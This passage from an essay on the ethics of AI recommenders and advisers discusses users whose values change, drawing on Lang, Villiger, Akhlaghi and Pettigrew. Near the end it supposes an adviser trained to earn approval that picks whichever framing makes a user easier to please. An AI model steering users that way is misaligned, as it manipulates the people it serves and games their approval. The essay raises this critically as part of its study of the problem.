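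An economic argument supports part of it. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped induce, so what people choose is not always independent evidence of their welfare. Finley's thousandth jazz video is therefore weak evidence in favour of the methods that led to the first. To cite Finley's enthusiasm in its defence, the company needs evidence not produced by its own influence, for example that Finley still goes to concerts after several months with the recommendations switched off.

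How much the company may rely on the preference should depend on how the company helped produce it. A teacher who openly taught a pupil to love jazz can fairly sell him a ticket to her concert. A company that used invented posts from friends to do the same owes Finley an explanation and an easy way to opt out before it sells them anything. But it shouldn't just cut off the music, because Finley loves jazz now, and taking it away without asking would be another change that someone else chose for them.

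## AI advisers and people whose values change

Finley never asked the recommender for a new taste in music, but people who consult an AI adviser do ask for help, often with decisions about work, love or children. They expect the adviser to serve their own values, but it is unclear what the adviser should do when those values are changing, or when the decision itself will change them.

### Which version of the user to follow

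In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) imagines an adviser that builds two models of its user from conversations, questionnaires and perhaps records of her online behaviour. One represents her as she is, and the other the person she would like to be. The adviser recommends whatever would bring her closer to that person.

In Lang's example, a lapsed vegetarian is staying with a generous host and asks whether to eat the meat dish he offers. Suppose she told the adviser last year that she wanted to be a strict vegetarian. It suggests declining, and she replies that she no longer sees herself that way. There are three possible explanations:

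- The adviser misunderstood her, and she only ever wanted to think more carefully about what she eats.
- She has really changed her mind.
- She still wants to be a vegetarian, but she is hungry and is making excuses.

When a person's values change, an AI adviser can have difficulty deciding which version of her to follow. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" holds to the values she began with. If she has thought for months and concluded that hospitality matters more than avoiding meat, it will still treat that conclusion as a lapse. An adviser that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she says she aspires to now. If she wants meat only because she is hungry, it will help her abandon something she still cares about.

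*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the problem with anchoring in Pettigrew's terms. A system that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to a user's past selves and none to her future ones. The paper suggests rapidly updating the system's model of the user's values, but that would make things worse for the vegetarian who is only hungry and hasn't changed her values.

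### Reasoning with the user

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. The adviser can compare what the user has said and done over long periods, but it depends on her to explain what is happening in her life. It presumes that she still holds last year's values unless something has changed, and if she says something has, it asks what. If she used to be a vegetarian, for example, she doesn't have to show that vegetarianism is mistaken, only that she has really moved away from it. The more abrupt, important and unexplained the change, the more support the adviser asks for. It can't overrule her choice of what to eat, but it can decline to revise its models until she gives it some reason to.

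By default, an AI adviser supports the outlook a person endorses on reflection. Guilt about departing from an old ideal suggests that she still holds it, whereas finding the ideal foreign suggests that she has dropped it. Neither sign is conclusive. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, and an adviser that relied on his guilt would have encouraged him to turn Jim in.

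Lang also discusses a user who gives up utilitarianism after his adviser tells him to donate more money than he can bear to. Finding a theory unbearable to live by is different from believing that it demands too much, and Lang thinks the adviser should be suspicious when someone moves from the first to the second. The adviser might ask the user whether his ideals ever seemed too demanding before, and what he did then. He may turn out to believe only that people must prevent serious harm when doing so requires little sacrifice.

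These rules work better for sudden changes than slow ones. Helen, the teacher who became a trader, would have had little trouble with such an adviser, because each step was small and had an obvious motive. The adviser could at least have shown her in her third year what she said in her first, but she might have answered that she had been naive. The rules also favour articulate people, since a user can change sincerely but be unable to explain why.

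Lang accepts that the adviser needs a theory of how values change, and that users can't choose this theory, because the adviser would have no fixed basis for judging whether they had changed. In a later reply to a critic, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration*, he suggests telling users which theory the adviser relies on. He leaves open how to help people who have little self-insight or can't sustain a long discussion. He also accepts that the adviser might help someone with repugnant aims, such as an aspiring eugenicist, pursue them more effectively, but replies that developers could exclude the worst values and that close questioning may weaken others.

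He also worries that users will believe what the adviser tells them about themselves, and that this may make its claims true. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) gives some reason for concern. Participants wrote advice on real people's dilemmas and completed a questionnaire about their values. Talking with language models temporarily shifted their priorities towards a personal focus. An adviser that updated its model of a user straight after a conversation might therefore record its own influence as a change in her values. Asking her again a few weeks later would be a simple precaution. In their study of conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues counted a change as genuine moral learning if the user had reflected on it and felt that the new view was authentically hers. A user could meet those criteria even if that feeling faded within days.

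### Whether the data exist

The vegetarian has lived with and without meat, but someone deciding whether to have a first child has only lived without one. Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that AI can't make such a choice rational, even if it draws correct conclusions whenever it has the relevant data.

Villiger thinks AI can help with other choices. In easy ones, where a person could in principle rank the options herself, AI finds options faster and improves her estimates of risks, such as the roughly 3 per cent chance that shellfish will cause an allergic reaction. In hard ones, where the options are on a par in Chang's sense, AI can help her commit. Someone torn between medicine and philosophy might recognize a reason in a chatbot's text and make it his own. If he simply did what the chatbot recommended, Villiger thinks, he would not be committing himself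 for any reason.

For transformative choices, his argument runs:

1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least a rough idea of how valuable each option would be for her.
2. She can't work this out for an experience of a kind she has never had.
3. An AI could work it out for her only from data that do not exist.
4. So an AI can't make her choice rational.

The first two premises are Paul's, and her critics have disputed both. To support the third, Villiger reviews the data an AI might use. Other parents' utilities don't help by themselves, because nobody knows how their scales compare with the prospective parent's. Other people's choices reveal little, because they didn't know which option would be better for them either. The prospective parent's own emails and viewing habits can't be used to predict anything without a generalization, such as that people who watch more baby videos enjoy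 parenthood more. Villiger concludes that a prediction can be based on other people's values about parenthood or on the prospective parent's values about other things, but never on her own values about parenthood.

He concedes that verbal ratings do better. If many parents rate how much they like parenthood on a seven-point scale, an AI can predict the rating of someone with a similar profile. But he objects that people may understand the labels differently, that the steps between labels may be unequal, and that liking an outcome is only part of its value.

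Researchers do have data of roughly this kind. Aassve, Luppi and Mencarini (2021), in *A first glance into the black box of life satisfaction surrounding childbearing*, tracked seventeen areas of satisfaction. *Parents’ life satisfaction prior to and following preterm birth* uses large German and British surveys that question the same households repeatedly. If such surveys included 1,000 people very like the man who feared becoming a boring father, and 700 of them were more satisfied after having a child, he would have usable odds. Villiger himself says that rational choice tolerates approximation and some ignorance, so his third premise looks too strong. The odds would come from other people, but so do the odds of a shellfish allergy, so this can't be a decisive objection.

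A more serious weakness is that the data come from people who had children, and many of them presumably wanted children more than this man does. Surveys of people who had children despite similar doubts would be more useful to him.

Villiger's best argument holds even if an AI could predict the man's future values perfectly. The prediction would not tell him how much weight to give those values against his present ones, because that is a normative question. In the earlier example, he valued childlessness at 8 and fatherhood at 3, but as a father he would have valued fatherhood at 9. An AI could predict all three numbers correctly and he would be no closer to a decision.

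Villiger's conclusion doesn't hold for every transformative choice. If fatherhood would be worth only 4 to him even as a father, on the same scale, then every weighting of his two selves gives it a score between 3 and 4, well below 8. He could then rationally stay childless without settling the weights.

Other researchers have tried to make the future self easier to imagine. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) had people facing a major decision talk to realistic, aged avatars of themselves, each supposedly having taken a different path. The avatars influenced their decisions. Villiger doubts that such conversations help people know any better who they would become, because the software only simulates having had the experience. He thinks someone deciding whether to have a child would find a real parent who used to be similar to them at least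 as helpful.

People may also treat a simulation as a forecast. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI supposedly predicted participants' choices. The researchers didn't say how reliable the AI was, yet some participants gave up a guaranteed reward, as if its prediction were correct. A man whose adviser tells him that he will be a devoted father might similarly stop considering the alternative.

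### Advice, persuasion and silence

In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) asks when it is permissible to try to stop someone from making a transformative choice. In one of his examples, Siavash wants to leave a well-paid job in the city to become a schoolteacher, and his best friend Shireen considers trying to stop him. She knows that he has expensive tastes, but she can't know whether he will still have them as a teacher or be able to afford them. Even if she knew, she would have to decide whether his present interests or his future ones should count. Akhlaghi therefore rejects rules that permit interference whenever the choice would be bad for the person.

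He proposes instead that people have a moral right to decide for themselves to discover who they will become. He bases this right on the value of self-making, since people see themselves as who they are partly because their own choices helped to make them that way. The right gives others a duty not to interfere unless something outweighs it. For example, the wrongness of murder outweighs it if someone wants to find out who he would become by going on a killing spree. The duty is stronger the more likely the choice is to change a person's core values, so interfering with a decision to go to university needs much better reasons than interfering with someone's first cheeseburger.

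Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as interference. Shireen respects Siavash's ability to reason when she gives him arguments, but she can still wrong him by arguing too early or too forcefully, or by talking as if she knew what teaching would be like for him. According to the University of Cambridge, Akhlaghi accepts that it can be justified to give people factual information when they ask for it. Christ's College, Cambridge adds that he doesn't expect people to make such choices completely alone.

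Duarte d′Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, agree that people interfere too readily in these choices but deny that there is a special right against it. They argue that the right would cover many choices unlikely to transform anyone, and that it can't hold for many choices that would transform someone. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, accepts the right and adds a right not to undergo transformative experiences. He imagines Samuel, a seventeen-year-old who has earned enough credits to start university a year early. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by making him skip his last year of school, even if he would end up happier.

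Akhlaghi is writing about friends and relatives, but his distinctions carry over to an AI adviser. If Siavash asks what teachers earn, the adviser should tell him. If he asks whether to leave his job, it can report how others who made the same move have fared. It would overstep by telling him that he would be miserable, or by raising the subject every evening after he had stopped asking. The right Silver describes means that it shouldn't press him to change either. Withholding information can also steer him, as it would if the adviser left out teachers' pay so that he would choose teaching.

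Good data would weaken the part of Akhlaghi's argument that rests on ignorance, since an adviser with reliable odds would know more than Shireen does. But Siavash could know the odds and still have good reason to want to make the decision himself.

Chipp-Miller and Davia (2026) argue that it is sometimes wrong to give someone new reasons to act, because this can change what that person's action expresses. If Shireen offered Siavash a free flat on condition that he taught, he might welcome the offer, but he could no longer show as clearly that he was teaching for the pupils' sake.

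### Advice that changes the judge

No adviser can avoid all influence, if only because it has to mention some option first. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) cites experiments in which people tended to prefer the first option they encountered. Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test for nudges relies on the judgment a person would make if he were fully informed and thinking clearly, but only after the nudge, which may have changed the values he judges by. For example, if a government nudged a contentedly childless man into adopting, he would probably come to love the child and be glad of the nudge.

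Asking him beforehand as well would protect this man, but not someone like Bykvist's bachelor, who would prefer marriage whether or not he married, but would hate being married. In Pettigrew's version, someone now values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120, but as a parent would value them at 12 and 8. He would approve of the nudge both before and after becoming a parent, yet it would take him from a life he values at 120 to one he would value at only 12.

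Pettigrew therefore asks both questions again, using a weighted average of the person's present and later utilities. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. This is less than 120, so the nudge is illegitimate.

The contentedly childless man values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but as a parent he would value parenthood at 128. With the same weights, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, and Pettigrew accepts the nudge. The man could block the nudge only by giving his present self about 97 per cent of the weight. The test, like the formula it comes from, makes a change easier to justify the more enthusiastic the later self would be.

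People are supposed to set their own weights, but many never have. In that case, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only on strong evidence that the person would choose weights that favour it, both before and after the nudge. Otherwise, he worries, governments could shape their citizens' ends. He has the same worry about any actor with great power over someone's life, and a company whose AI assistant advises millions of people might well be such an actor.

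Suppose an AI adviser can foresee that the man who feared becoming boring will stay childless if it first mentions the sleepless nights, and will have a child if it first mentions how much fathers love their children. He will be glad of the advice either way, so his later approval can't show which opening is better. If developers trained the adviser to earn approval, it might use the opening that will make him easier to please.

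If w is the weight on the man's present self, fatherhood scores 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w on Pettigrew's test, which is more than 8 only if w is below 1/6. With equal weights, the adviser may steer him away from fatherhood but not towards it. Under Akhlaghi's duty, the adviser may not steer him away either, unless something outweighs his right to find out who he would become.

Here the duty seems the better guide, because the man asked for help in deciding and the adviser can give it without steering him. The adviser can describe both openings and the effects it expects each to have, and ask how much he wants his present values to count. The wording of that question could also influence him, so he may do better to discuss it with friends before he answers. If he still has no answer, the adviser shouldn't answer for him.
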